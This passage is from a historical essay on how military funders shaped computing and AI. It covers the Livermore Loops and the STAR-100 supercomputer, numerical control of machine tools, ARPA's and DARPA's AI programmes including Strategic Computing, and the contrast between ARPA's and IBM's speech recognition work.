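John von Neumann developed the other method, Monte Carlo simulation, at Los Alamos from a suggestion by Stanislaw Ulam. It uses random numbers to study processes such as a nuclear chain reaction. A program might follow one neutron at a time and draw a number to decide whether the neutron escapes, bounces off a nucleus or splits one. Each outcome sends the program to different instructions, which programmers call branching. Branches slow a pipeline because the computer cannot start the next instruction until it knows which one it is. IBM's Stretch, a supercomputer that Los Alamos staff had helped to design, was supposed to run Monte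 Carlo programs 240 times as fast as an earlier IBM machine, the 704, but ran them only 11 times as fast.

The laboratories' mission was unusually specific, but it did not point to a single computer architecture, because they needed both methods and a computer that was ideal for one could be poor at the other.

### The secret program and the public sample

In 1964 the computer designer Daniel Slotnick offered to build Livermore a machine called SOLOMON, in which 1,024 small processors would carry out the same operation at once on different data. The design was ideal for mesh problems, and Livermore's computer specialists were enthusiastic. But the Atomic Energy Commission would not fund its development and agreed only to lease a finished machine. Slotnick's employer, Westinghouse, would not take that risk. Control Data Corporation won the competition with a vector computer, the STAR-100.

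Livermore wanted a faster machine for mesh problems because of its weapons mission, but the commission's payment terms probably determined which machine it got. A funder's purchasing rules can matter as much as its purpose, and historians could easily confuse the effects of the two.

Secrecy then caused trouble with the STAR-100. Its designers had no security clearance, so they could not see the programs it was supposed to run. Livermore declassified a short piece of Coronet, its main weapons program of the 1960s, and the contract used this sample to test the machine's speed. But the sample contained no branches that depended on the data, which made it too easy for a vector computer. The STAR-100 ran it seven times as fast as Control Data's previous supercomputer, which was better than the contract required. Livermore's staff told MacKenzie that the machine fell short of their expectations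 even though it met their specifications. They managed to run only twelve of the laboratory's several hundred weapons programs successfully on it.

The STAR-100 is the clearest case of the laboratories' influence on architecture, since Livermore commissioned it and its designers optimised it for the long rows of numbers common in Livermore's work. It also shows how engineers can end up designing for a test instead of the need it was meant to represent. Control Data's engineers met their target, but the people who set it could not tell them everything it left out.

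The declassified sample later became part of a benchmark, a shared test for comparing computers. Francis McMahon, who worked on Livermore's compilers (programs that translate code into instructions the hardware can run), often gave talks to weapons designers on writing faster code. He used short examples to show how much branches slowed a program down. He then realised that a new computer's speed on these examples predicted its speed on complete weapons programs. The examples became the Livermore Loops, and the piece of Coronet was number 18. Netlib's *Performance Range*, a page from an online library of mathematical software, describes 24 loops taken from working programs at Livermore and used since the early 1970s to assess computers.

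Outsiders could run the loops without seeing a weapons program, and the test spread well beyond Livermore. McMahon wrote in the benchmark's source file that most computer vendors had run it and could give customers their results. The results were in megaflops, or millions of floating-point operations per second, and Netlib's *Early Benchmark Efforts* credits the loops with originating the use of that unit to measure performance. Floating-point arithmetic handles numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³, and scientists use it because their quantities vary so widely in size.

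Livermore could not control how others used its measure. Manufacturers tended to quote the ordinary average of a computer's speeds on different loops, which made their machines look faster. Suppose a computer runs one loop at 100 megaflops and another at 10, and both loops contain the same amount of arithmetic. The ordinary average is 55, but the slow loop takes most of the time, so the computer's overall speed is the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/10), or about 18. McMahon thought the range between the ordinary average and the harmonic mean would have described a machine better.

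### A definition that lasted

MacKenzie concluded that the laboratories did much to define a supercomputer as a machine that is exceptionally fast at floating-point arithmetic. Businesses cared little about floating-point speed. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes, wanted to manipulate large amounts of data flexibly, often in non-numerical ways. Weather forecasters and some engineers did want fast arithmetic but had much less money to spend. Four of the eight Stretch computers IBM sold went to nuclear research and development, including laboratories in Britain and France.

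The laboratories had much less effect on specific architectures. They persuaded Control Data to change how its 6600 computer handled zeros, and they influenced some instructions for rearranging data in later Cray machines. They also got a mode added to Stretch that helped users detect rounding errors. These changes were useful, but none altered a computer's basic design. In the 1980s Los Alamos could not even persuade Cray Research to add the debugging hardware it wanted.

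MacKenzie attributes this largely to Seymour Cray, the leading American designer of supercomputers. Cray visited Livermore to ask how often its programs branched, but he also listened to the National Security Agency, and his machines ran many kinds of program well. That brought him more customers, which made him less dependent on any one of them.

People within a laboratory could disagree about what it needed. A historical article summarised by Cameron (2017), in *Purchasing Power*, describes how computing experts and users at Los Alamos argued over what they wanted from a supercomputer when the laboratory chose one in the mid-1960s. But people at the laboratory later remembered the change of supplier as smooth.

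The laboratories had one broad, unintended effect on computer architecture. Their programs contained approximations that weapons designers had checked against real nuclear explosions. New methods would have needed new tests, and the number of tests was falling. Designers therefore preferred to adapt old programs, which favoured computers that could run them with few changes over machines with hundreds or thousands of processors. MacKenzie thinks Livermore's choice of the STAR-100 over SOLOMON may have been crucial in keeping Slotnick's approach out of mainstream supercomputing.

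The floating-point measure is a better example of a funder's lasting influence than anything in Whirlwind. Its origin in Livermore's work is documented. The preferences of businesses and codebreakers are good evidence that other big customers would have chosen differently, though MacKenzie accepts that his conclusion is a matter of judgement. The measure also outlasted the laboratories' dominance of the market, which ended in the early 1980s, and engineers now count the computation used to train AI models in floating-point operations. But training is mostly floating-point arithmetic, so AI researchers might well have adopted the measure without Livermore's example.

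### Who controls the machine tool

The Air Force paid for a new way to control machine tools, which cut metal into parts. In *Forces of Production* (2011, a reissue of a book from the 1980s), the historian David Noble argues that the design of this control method reflected a struggle over power in the factory.

Engineers had at least two ways to automate a machine tool. In 1946–47 engineers at General Electric developed record-playback, in which the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part once, then repeated them. Numerical control started with a mathematical description of the part, which a programmer converted into instructions for the cutting tool. The Air Force backed numerical control at MIT from 1949 to 1959. The armed forces spent $62 million on development alone, according to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of teaching notes on Noble's argument,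 and the result was too expensive for small firms.

According to Noble, the Air Force created the market for numerical control, and manufacturers rejected equally promising methods because those methods left control of production with skilled workers instead of managers and programmers. The publisher's description of the original edition of Noble's *Forces of Production* qualifies this explanation with the words "among other reasons".

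The Air Force sold numerical control to managers as a way of giving orders. In the mid-1960s it made a film called *Modern Manufacturing: A Command Performance*. The blog post *Your Tax Dollars at Work* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Noble describes a manager in the film sketching a part, leaning towards a microphone and barking, "Orders to the plant!" The film is good evidence of what the Air Force thought would appeal to managers, but not of why engineers had chosen the technology more than a decade earlier.

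Noble's critics accepted much of his history but not his conclusion about workers. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the tool and die industry, argued that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it was practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen a workshop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and thought the machinist now controlled the planning as well as the cutting. Kuttner accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said these firms had fewer than 10 per cent of the machines.

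James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that the figures did not support Kuttner, because plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment in 1983. But Fallows thought Noble had overstated the harm to skilled workers. Prices had been falling and the smallest workshops were increasing their share, so Kuttner's experience might become more typical.

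The Air Force's funding of numerical control is easy to trace, and the technology plainly outlived that support. Unlike most such histories, this one also includes an actual alternative from a private company, record-playback. But Noble's explanation applies to private managers as well as to the Air Force. If managers wanted to take control from machinists, they might eventually have chosen numerical control whoever had paid to develop it. The Air Force's money made an expensive method available, but it is much less clear that the method prevailed because of a distinctively military purpose. Kuttner's workshops also suggest that a technology can spread without the division of labour its first users built around it.

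### Gaps in the record

Noble could not fully check the Air Force's motives because vital Air Force records had been destroyed before his research began. He also said openly that he wanted to help the labour movement by showing that people could design technology differently. This aim does not make his account wrong, but it matters more where the documents that might contradict him no longer exist.

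The surviving record of Whirlwind favours the people who built it. The MITRE Corporation, which grew out of the project, paid for Redmond and Smith's history and issued it in 1975, when its president was Robert Everett, Forrester's former deputy. Redmond and Smith treat the project's critics fairly, but they rely on interviews with Forrester and Everett for parts of the story. Volmar similarly argues that SAGE's reputation for technical success owes much to accounts by engineers who had staked their careers on the system.

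Letters and minutes can show that Forrester proposed a combat computer before the Air Force wanted one, but they are less useful for judging whether he would have thought of it while working for an airline. Engineers also had little reason to write down ideas they knew no sponsor would pay for, so the choices a funder affected most may have left the fewest records.

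## Archival cases from ARPA's AI programmes, 1962–1993

ARPA's computing office, which opened under J. C. R. Licklider in 1962, let the researchers it funded choose most of their own problems, whereas the weapons laboratories could tell a manufacturer what they needed to calculate. If a military mission can shape research without written requirements, there should be evidence of its influence in the AI that ARPA's office funded over the next thirty years.

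### Money with few conditions

Licklider was a psychologist who had taken part in the air-defence study that led to SAGE, and he wanted people and computers to work together as partners. He found good researchers and gave them generous grants. His office was tiny, with a director, a few programme managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*). The managers knew the field personally and could approve a proposal in weeks, while other agencies took months or years. They built up eight "centers of excellence", university groups large enough to train the next generation of researchers, and renewed the contracts of at least three of them every three years.

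The main centres for AI were MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University). Everett's *A Protean Technology* dates ARPA's work on AI from 1963, when Licklider funded Project MAC at MIT. The project had an annual budget of $2.3 million, about a third of which went to AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council. Licklider worked on the proposal with Robert Fano, a former colleague at MIT, then apparently reviewed it without outside advice and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. He later returned to MIT and ran the project.

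ARPA asked for very little in return for its grants in the 1960s. Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie, said of the funding, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". His group told the agency about its plans only in general terms.

Other funders worked differently. Aspray (1989), *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*, recorded the memories of a Stanford computer scientist who had received ARPA money since the mid-1960s. Feigenbaum recalled that a typical NSF grant was then $25,000 to $35,000 a year, and that the most anyone could expect was about $75,000. That paid for one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary. ARPA's support for Feigenbaum's group grew from about $200,000 to $800,000, partly because Licklider told him he was asking for half as much as he should.

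A researcher could do theoretical work on an NSF grant, but could not build a large experimental program. ARPA's larger grants therefore favoured AI research in which people built big systems and saw what they could do. This effect came from the size of the grants, and a funder without a defence mission could also make large ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, eventually gave Feigenbaum more than ARPA did, though each renewal required a review by other scientists that took about half a year of his group's time.

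### Who set the agenda

Newell said of ARPA's computing office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves". The office recruited its directors from the community it funded, and they usually returned to that community after a few years. Each year it brought its leading grantees together for a few days, and Feigenbaum remembered 20 or 30 people discussing their science and helping the staff plan the next year or two of projects. He also said that the technical content of his proposals was "100%" the researchers' own, and that no one objected if he decided halfway through a year that a different problem was more interesting. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, considers this freedom the essential part of ARPA's contribution to AI.

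The office's directors nevertheless proposed projects of their own. Licklider visited Feigenbaum, then a little-known assistant professor at Berkeley, to suggest that he start an AI project. Licklider also wanted Berkeley to develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, on a medium-sized machine, in competition with MIT's work on large ones. Larry Roberts, a later director, proposed connecting the grantees' computers in a network. Many grantees disliked the idea because they feared that outsiders would use up their time and machines, but Roberts built the network anyway. It became the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Roberts also began the 1970s speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee.

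The researchers chose their methods and many of their problems, while the office decided which areas would grow. But the people in the office were also computer researchers, and their plans did not necessarily come from the armed forces. Roland and Shiman found that the ARPANET began without direct military support or demand, and that the armed services became interested once it worked. In the 1960s the office often counted anything good for the country as "useful to the military", according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

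Historians disagree about how much ARPA's military mission shaped the research it funded. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh cites Edwards's view that Licklider's vision of interactive computing came from military concerns with command and control. Haigh prefers to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Licklider's years in air defence support Edwards's view, at least on interactive computing, but it is harder to find a military purpose in the AI laboratories' work.

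DENDRAL, the program that established Feigenbaum's reputation, is a useful case because it had several funders. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, using rules supplied by chemists. The first money came partly from NASA, which expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. ARPA then supported it, as did NIH. There is no sign that the program changed direction to suit ARPA. The choice of chemistry fits NASA's mission much better than ARPA's, and the group's later work on medical diagnosis fits NIH's. Perhaps ARPA had so little visible influence because it was the least demanding of the three.

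### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield added a condition to the following year's defence budget that allowed the Defense Department to support only research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Mansfield wanted to limit the department's power, which many Americans thought had got out of control during the Vietnam War, and to leave basic research to civilian agencies such as the NSF. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply with it. In 1972 ARPA became DARPA, with "Defense" added to its name as a reminder of its purpose.

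Feigenbaum told Aspray that researchers at Stanford then tried for the first time to explain the military relevance of their work, although what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". The agency's staff, he said, thought these attempts were silly, so they wrote their own justifications and attached them to the proposals before sending them to the agency's front office. The researchers never saw this text, which did not appear in Stanford's copies. Some students later obtained the agency's versions under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, with military purposes he had never heard of.

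This is pure relabelling, because the researchers did not know about the label. A historian with only the agency's copy of a proposal would think that McCarthy was working on a military problem, while one with only Stanford's copy would think that he was not, though both copies would be genuine. The justification is good evidence of what the staff thought would satisfy their superiors and Congress, but almost worthless as evidence of why McCarthy's group did the research. Counting the military terms in such files would mostly measure how diligently the staff wrote justifications.

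Feigenbaum was speaking about twenty years later and warned that his memory of the details was dim. He also had reason to present the work as his own. But Roland and Shiman report the same practice at the agency. Its staff often sent the centres' annual budgets back with advice on how to describe the research, and sometimes rewrote them in terms Congress wanted to hear.

The military mission could have influenced research even when the staff relabelled work to fit it. They could attach a military purpose only to work they had already decided to support, and researchers may have dropped ideas that nobody could plausibly connect with defence. Roberts, who ran the office when the amendment passed, remembered changes to both the description of the work and the work itself. The office wrote its submissions to Congress to emphasise the possible impact of AI rather than the theory. He also said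 that the amendment "made us have more development work compared to the research work", so that the office could defend the mixture.

### A harder decade, and a growing field

The pressure increased when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975. He asked six questions about every proposal, including what was new about it, how to measure its success and what its "mid-term exams" would be. A group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people without asking questions, and he called that irresponsible. In the early 1970s the computing office had spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research. Under Heilmeier those proportions were roughly reversed.

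Budget categories are easy to relabel too, so this reversal may exaggerate how much the work changed, but some of the change was certainly real. Heilmeier promoted a simulated naval command centre that could run war games for the Pacific Fleet, and DARPA moved money away from robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had set up an AI centre in 1966 to develop machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". The centre had built a robot called Shakey and produced lasting work on planning and machine vision. Critics attacked it anyway because the agency's expectations had changed, and the research could now be faulted for not meeting a military description that had done no harm in 1966.

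The best-known laboratories suffered less than their complaints suggest. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. Feigenbaum could not remember any large cuts, but he recalled an earlier director, Steve Lukasik, asking what AI had done for him lately. The researchers answered with a long document in which DENDRAL was the main success. Lukasik then told a meeting of grantees that a normal project's funding fell to zero after five years, and drew AI's funding on the board as a horizontal line.

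Popular histories often describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period when money and interest dried up. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM argues that this winter never happened. Its main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) AI group. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

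Haigh accepts that any slowdown was worst in the few laboratories that depended on DARPA. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience became the history of the field. Most of the growth happened elsewhere, which is good evidence that AI no longer depended on one patron to survive. It is weaker evidence about whether DARPA still influenced the content of AI research, because joining a society is easy and a membership count does not show what the members studied or where they got their ideas. Students trained at the funded laboratories also took jobs at other universities and could have carried those laboratories' interests with them.

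### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, was the strongest attempt to derive AI research from military uses. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history, but later withdrew its funding and never gave them full access to its files. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former staff.

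The plan DARPA published in October 1983 had three military applications, one for each of the main services. Each was supposed to require AI software that did not yet exist, which would require new kinds of computer, which would in turn require new chips. Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020) and Roland and Shiman describe how the planners matched applications to branches of AI. All three would depend on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

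| Application | Service | Other AI it needed | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Machine vision | An expert system of about 6,500 rules, when existing ones had about 2,000 |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Speech understanding | Monitoring of an aircraft's basic systems up to 100 times as fast as existing computers allowed |
| Battle management | Navy | Understanding of written and spoken language | An expert system of about 20,000 rules |

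The plan for battle management was meant to derive technical requirements from a military task. The system would use uncertain reports to estimate where enemy and friendly forces were, suggest strikes, simulate their results, write a plan of operations and explain it. The planners calculated that this would take about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, about 300 times what ordinary computers could manage. Letting officers question the system in English would take another billion instructions a second. To process signals in space, the system would need chips made of gallium arsenide, which is faster than silicon and better able to withstand a nuclear attack.

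The drafts of the plan show that it developed in almost the opposite order from the one it presents, in which a naval officer's needs determined the material of a chip.

### How the applications got into the plan

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had first proposed the programme in September 1982. He wanted to restore funding for computer research and thought chips, computer designs and AI were ready for rapid progress. His paper listed sixteen AI capabilities, from understanding speech to planning. He wrote little about weapons in it and expected only one or two specific applications to get far in the first six years. He proposed spending about $700 million to compete with Japan, which had announced its own project to build intelligent computers.

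Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the idea but did not think Congress would pay for it in that form. Members and their aides had told him they wanted a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper, who had run a NASA centre, wanted specific products with dates attached. Kahn thought this was a misunderstanding of research, and compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before setting out. Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon nevertheless asked a panel of defence advisers to look for military uses.

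By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat in the proposal. The draft now included a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle, but the applications would receive only $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase. Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, led a rewrite that autumn while Kahn was in hospital. The underwater vehicle became a land vehicle, which gave the Army a project. Kahn had expected better chips and computers to make applications possible, but in the new version the applications set the requirements for all the technology they relied on. Cooper still needed a timetable, so Kahn asked researchers, most of whom already had ARPA money, to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years.

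Much of this was large-scale relabelling. The three layers of technology hardly changed in thirteen months, while the reasons for them changed twice. DARPA had decided to support better AI and then looked for problems that officers might care about, rather than starting with a problem officers had brought that turned out to need better AI.

The applications did affect the research, however. As Cooper's influence grew, the list of AI capabilities shrank from sixteen to twelve and then to four: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Planning and reasoning were no longer listed separately, though work on expert systems could include some of both. These cuts are better evidence of a funder changing research than anything in the final plan, because the earlier drafts show what the researchers' advocate would have done without the pressure. That pressure came much more from Congress's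 wish for visible military results than from the needs of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

### What came of it

Strategic Computing greatly increased spending on AI. According to the National Research Council, federal funding for AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Funding for basic research roughly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, but its share of the total fell from 42 to 31 per cent. These figures fit both Kevles's account and Forman's, since basic research grew while the field as a whole moved towards its funder's practical needs.

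The money also went to different people. About 60 per cent of the programme's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. New contracting laws contributed to this change of style, much as payment terms had affected Livermore's choice of supercomputer. According to the Good Science Project, agencies now had to advertise contracts worth more than $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids, whereas in Licklider's day a manager could ask a researcher directly for a proposal.

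The plan for applications to drive technology development, down to the chips, began to fail almost immediately. In 1984, DARPA moved the gallium arsenide work to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The teams building the applications could either wait for AI that might never arrive or design their systems around what they could already buy, in which case the applications would not push the technology forward. Several contractors also had trouble meeting the major projects' milestones.

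Salisbury reports mixed results. The programme's greatest ambition was a general-purpose expert system, which it never produced. It made progress on vision for particular tasks, but a vision system developed for driving could not be adapted to manufacturing. Speech recognition and language understanding did much better, and both moved from the laboratory into military and commercial use. Salisbury attributes their success to faster parallel computers and the help of linguists, so it is hard to say how much the pilot's associate or naval battle management contributed.

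Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, thought the goal of general-purpose AI had been too ambitious from the start. He concentrated on helping people operate military systems, plan under time pressure and train. At about the same time, cuts in defence research reduced DARPA's budget by $47.5 million. Managers wrote but never released a plan for a second phase, in which "machine intelligence" became part of "software". The agency stopped mentioning the programme to Congress after 1988, and its AI goals had disappeared by 1990. Work on fast parallel computers continued as "high-performance computing", with new goals such as predicting the weather.

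Few of the programme's military purposes seem to have left a lasting mark on AI. Parallel computing survived best, but it had so many uses that its supporters could justify funding it for weather forecasting instead of machine intelligence. The commercial success of speech recognition is also weak evidence of military influence, since companies wanted it for their own reasons. Some effects on the profession may have lasted longer. ARPA helped make MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon the leading centres of AI, and they still are. This can be traced to the way Licklider gave grants. The NSF, which gave small awards to a wider spread of recipients, would probably have produced a less concentrated field.

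### The dispute among computer scientists

Strategic Computing had critics from the beginning, and some of them knew its founders well. Severo Ornstein had worked on SAGE, and he and Kahn had written the technical parts of the winning bid to build the ARPANET. In 1981 Ornstein and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where Conway also worked, started a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. The group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Brian Cantwell Smith was its first president, and Lucy Suchman was a director of its Palo Alto chapter.

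Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised ARPA's Strategic Computing programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, attributing the plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". They belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose main argument was technical (Finn and DuPont, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, 2020). Its members argued that large programs contain errors, that those in Strategic Computing and Reagan's missile shield probably would too, and that nobody should therefore build them. Some members also believed that militarising computing was wrong even if the programs worked, and the members disagreed about whether to say so. The technical objection gave them more authority as experts, but better software could in principle answer it.

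Other observers worried about the timetable, because the plan depended on breakthroughs arriving in order and a delay in one technology could hold up everything that relied on it. The plan had already stated that its charts were not a fixed schedule and that managers would adjust the programme as opportunities arose. Kahn defended the programme more broadly, arguing that the country leading in computing would have "the keys to world leadership in the twenty-first century". On that view, the research would strengthen the United States even if the applications failed. That was a reasonable argument for funding computer science, but Cooper had used a different one to sell the programme to Congress.

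The critics were right about the timetable and about general-purpose AI, but it is less clear that the plan's exaggeration came from naivety, as they claimed. Kahn had resisted promising products by particular dates, and added such promises because Cooper thought Congress would not fund the plan without them. If that explains the exaggeration, the funder's mission most obviously affected what computer scientists promised. People later judged AI by those promises when the money ran short.

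Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, defended military funding on different grounds. According to Haigh, he thought Defense Department money did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education Departments would have. He was comparing a generous patron he knew with two that had never funded his laboratory, so his remark is open to Forman's objection about the illusion of autonomy.

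Few of the people best placed to judge DARPA's programme had much reason to complain about it. Finn and DuPont note that Xerox was known as a place to do computer research without pressure to apply for DARPA money, and some members of Ornstein's group lost opportunities because military funding was so common elsewhere. The best-known critique came from people with a different employer, which suggests that silence among DARPA's grantees is weak evidence that they agreed with the programme, though it does not make the critique correct.

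## The same problem under different funders

Speech recognition and driverless vehicles can be compared in the same way as machine translation, because teams with different funders worked on each problem at about the same time. The second team's work shows what another funder's money produced. A funder's mission is one possible explanation for a choice the teams made differently, but an unlikely one for a choice they shared.

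The teams' people, computers and exact tasks may also explain the difference, but two checks help separate these causes. If teams with the same funder use opposite methods, the funder probably did not determine the method. If a researcher keeps nearly the same method after changing funders, the researcher's training probably explains the method better than the funding does.

### ARPA's thousand words

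ARPA's speech programme of 1971–1976 had unusually exact aims, which *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists in full. By 1976 a computer was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room through a good microphone. It was to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task. It had to make fewer than 10 per cent semantic errors and run in a few times real time on a machine capable of 100 million instructions a second.

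Little in these targets is specific to defence. They assumed a quiet room, which a pilot rarely has, and the teams tested their systems on requests for documents, travel planning and data retrieval. RAND did study how voice processing could meet defence requirements, but the programme was about halfway through when Turn's *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (1974) was submitted to ARPA as part of that study.

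The choice of "semantic error" as the measure mattered more. A system could mishear a word and still pass if it sent the right query to the database. Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon, got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of its test sentences but got the meaning wrong in only 9 per cent. Semantic error is a sensible measure for a machine that answers questions or takes orders, but a poor one for a machine that types dictated letters.

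Hearsay-II combined guesses from separate programs, each of which used one kind of knowledge to deal with sounds, syllables, words or grammar. Each program wrote its guesses, with a credibility rating for each, in a shared database called the blackboard, where the other programs could use them. A scheduler then chose the most promising guess to extend. When a speaker asked "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the system also pursued a phrase beginning "Are Reddy cited by" before choosing the correct sentence.

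Harpy, from the same university, did most of its work in advance. A program took 13 hours to combine the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into one network of 15,000 points. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy moved through the sound from left to right, scored each path on how well it matched, and dropped any path that scored too far below the best. It typically compared only about 3 per cent of the network with the sound.

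| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average number of possible next words | Semantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| System Development Corporation | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Only Harpy clearly met ARPA's targets. This judgement is credible because it comes from Erman and colleagues, who built its rival, Hearsay-II. The other two teams had attempted much harder tasks, with far more words possible at each point, so error rates are not a fair way to rank the four designs.

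All these teams had the same funder and the same written targets, yet they built quite different systems. Erman and colleagues attribute the differences to the teams' backgrounds. Bolt Beranek and Newman knew about language and phonetics, the Stanford Research Institute was interested in meaning and conversation, and Carnegie Mellon liked working on how to organise large systems. The researchers' own interests mostly determined how they pursued the targets ARPA had set.

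### IBM looks for something to compute

IBM started speech research for a very different reason. According to *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), the company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for every existing need and that its business would dry up. Someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing. A task force studied the idea in 1971, and a research group started work early in 1972.

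Frederick Jelinek, an engineer from Cornell University, came for a summer job and took over the group after IBM failed to reach an agreement with Jonathan Allen of MIT. Jelinek and a colleague, Lalit Bahl, had both written doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. They treated speech as such a message. The speaker's words, W, pass through a noisy channel and come out as a sound, A, and the recogniser looks for the words that were most probably sent:

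Ŵ = argmax P(W | A) = argmax P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term on the right is the probability that these words would produce this sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say these words. "Tell Bob" and "till Bob" sound much alike, so the first term hardly separates them. The second term favors "tell Bob" because people say it far more often.

The group initially used an artificial grammar, as the ARPA teams did. In about 1978 it switched to real text, IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A linguist in the group had once offered to write "a little grammar" of English, but never did. IBM instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. Many perfectly good sequences never occurred in the text, and a count of zero would have made the recogniser reject them. The group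 therefore mixed three frequencies:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. If a three-word sequence never appears in the text, the two-word and one-word frequencies still give it some probability. The resulting system, Tangora, ran in nearly real time by 1984, though speakers had to pause between words and train it on their own voices.

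IBM's task followed from its business, since its customers' offices handled a lot of correspondence. Its statistical method is harder to attribute to the company. Erman and colleagues note that IBM's stated goals left little room for the tight restrictions on grammar and subject that the ARPA teams exploited, which could explain why IBM needed statistics about ordinary language. But Jelinek's group already included information theorists and had adopted its statistical formula while it was still working with an artificial grammar, before it turned to office letters.

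The historian Xiaochang Li gives more weight to the commercial motive. According to Green's (2026) review of Li's book *Divination Engines*, Li argues that IBM adopted methods requiring large amounts of data and brute-force computation because it needed a market for more powerful computers, and that it did so before there was enough machine-readable text for these methods to work well.

In 1969 J. R. Pierce of AT&T's Bell Laboratories called for a halt to speech recognition research, insisting that it would succeed only when computers had a native speaker's knowledge of language, according to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019). So the profit motive did not always lead companies to statistical methods. Li could reply that AT&T sold telephone service and had no need to create demand for computing, so the case fits Li's argument well.

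A system called Dragon is a bigger problem for Li's explanation. James and Janet Baker developed it as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, within ARPA's programme, using the same kind of statistical model IBM came to rely on. Jelinek considered it the best of the programme's recognisers. His memory of the programme is unreliable in places, since he describes its test sentences as questions about warships, but Dragon certainly existed. ARPA therefore funded both approaches. IBM then hired the Bakers, which did more to separate the two funders' work than any difference in their missions.

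IBM's group also introduced perplexity, a measure of task difficulty that researchers still use. The ARPA teams measured difficulty by branching factor, the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek thought this misleading because it counts a rare word as heavily as a common one. If ten words are possible, but speakers choose one of them 91 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the branching factor is 10. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy here is about 0.72, so the perplexity is about 1.6, which is much closer to how hard the choice is.

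Perplexity does well on two of the tests for a lasting mark, because it outlived the group and researchers with another funder were using something else at the time. It does badly on the third, because it came from the information theory Jelinek had learned at MIT, and there is no sign that IBM's wish to sell computers influenced it.

### From codebreaking to dictation

Dragon and IBM both used the hidden Markov model, which has a military history of its own. The model describes a process that moves between unseen states, each of which produces observable signals. In speech, the hidden states are the sounds a speaker intends, and the signals are measurements of the sound that reaches the microphone.

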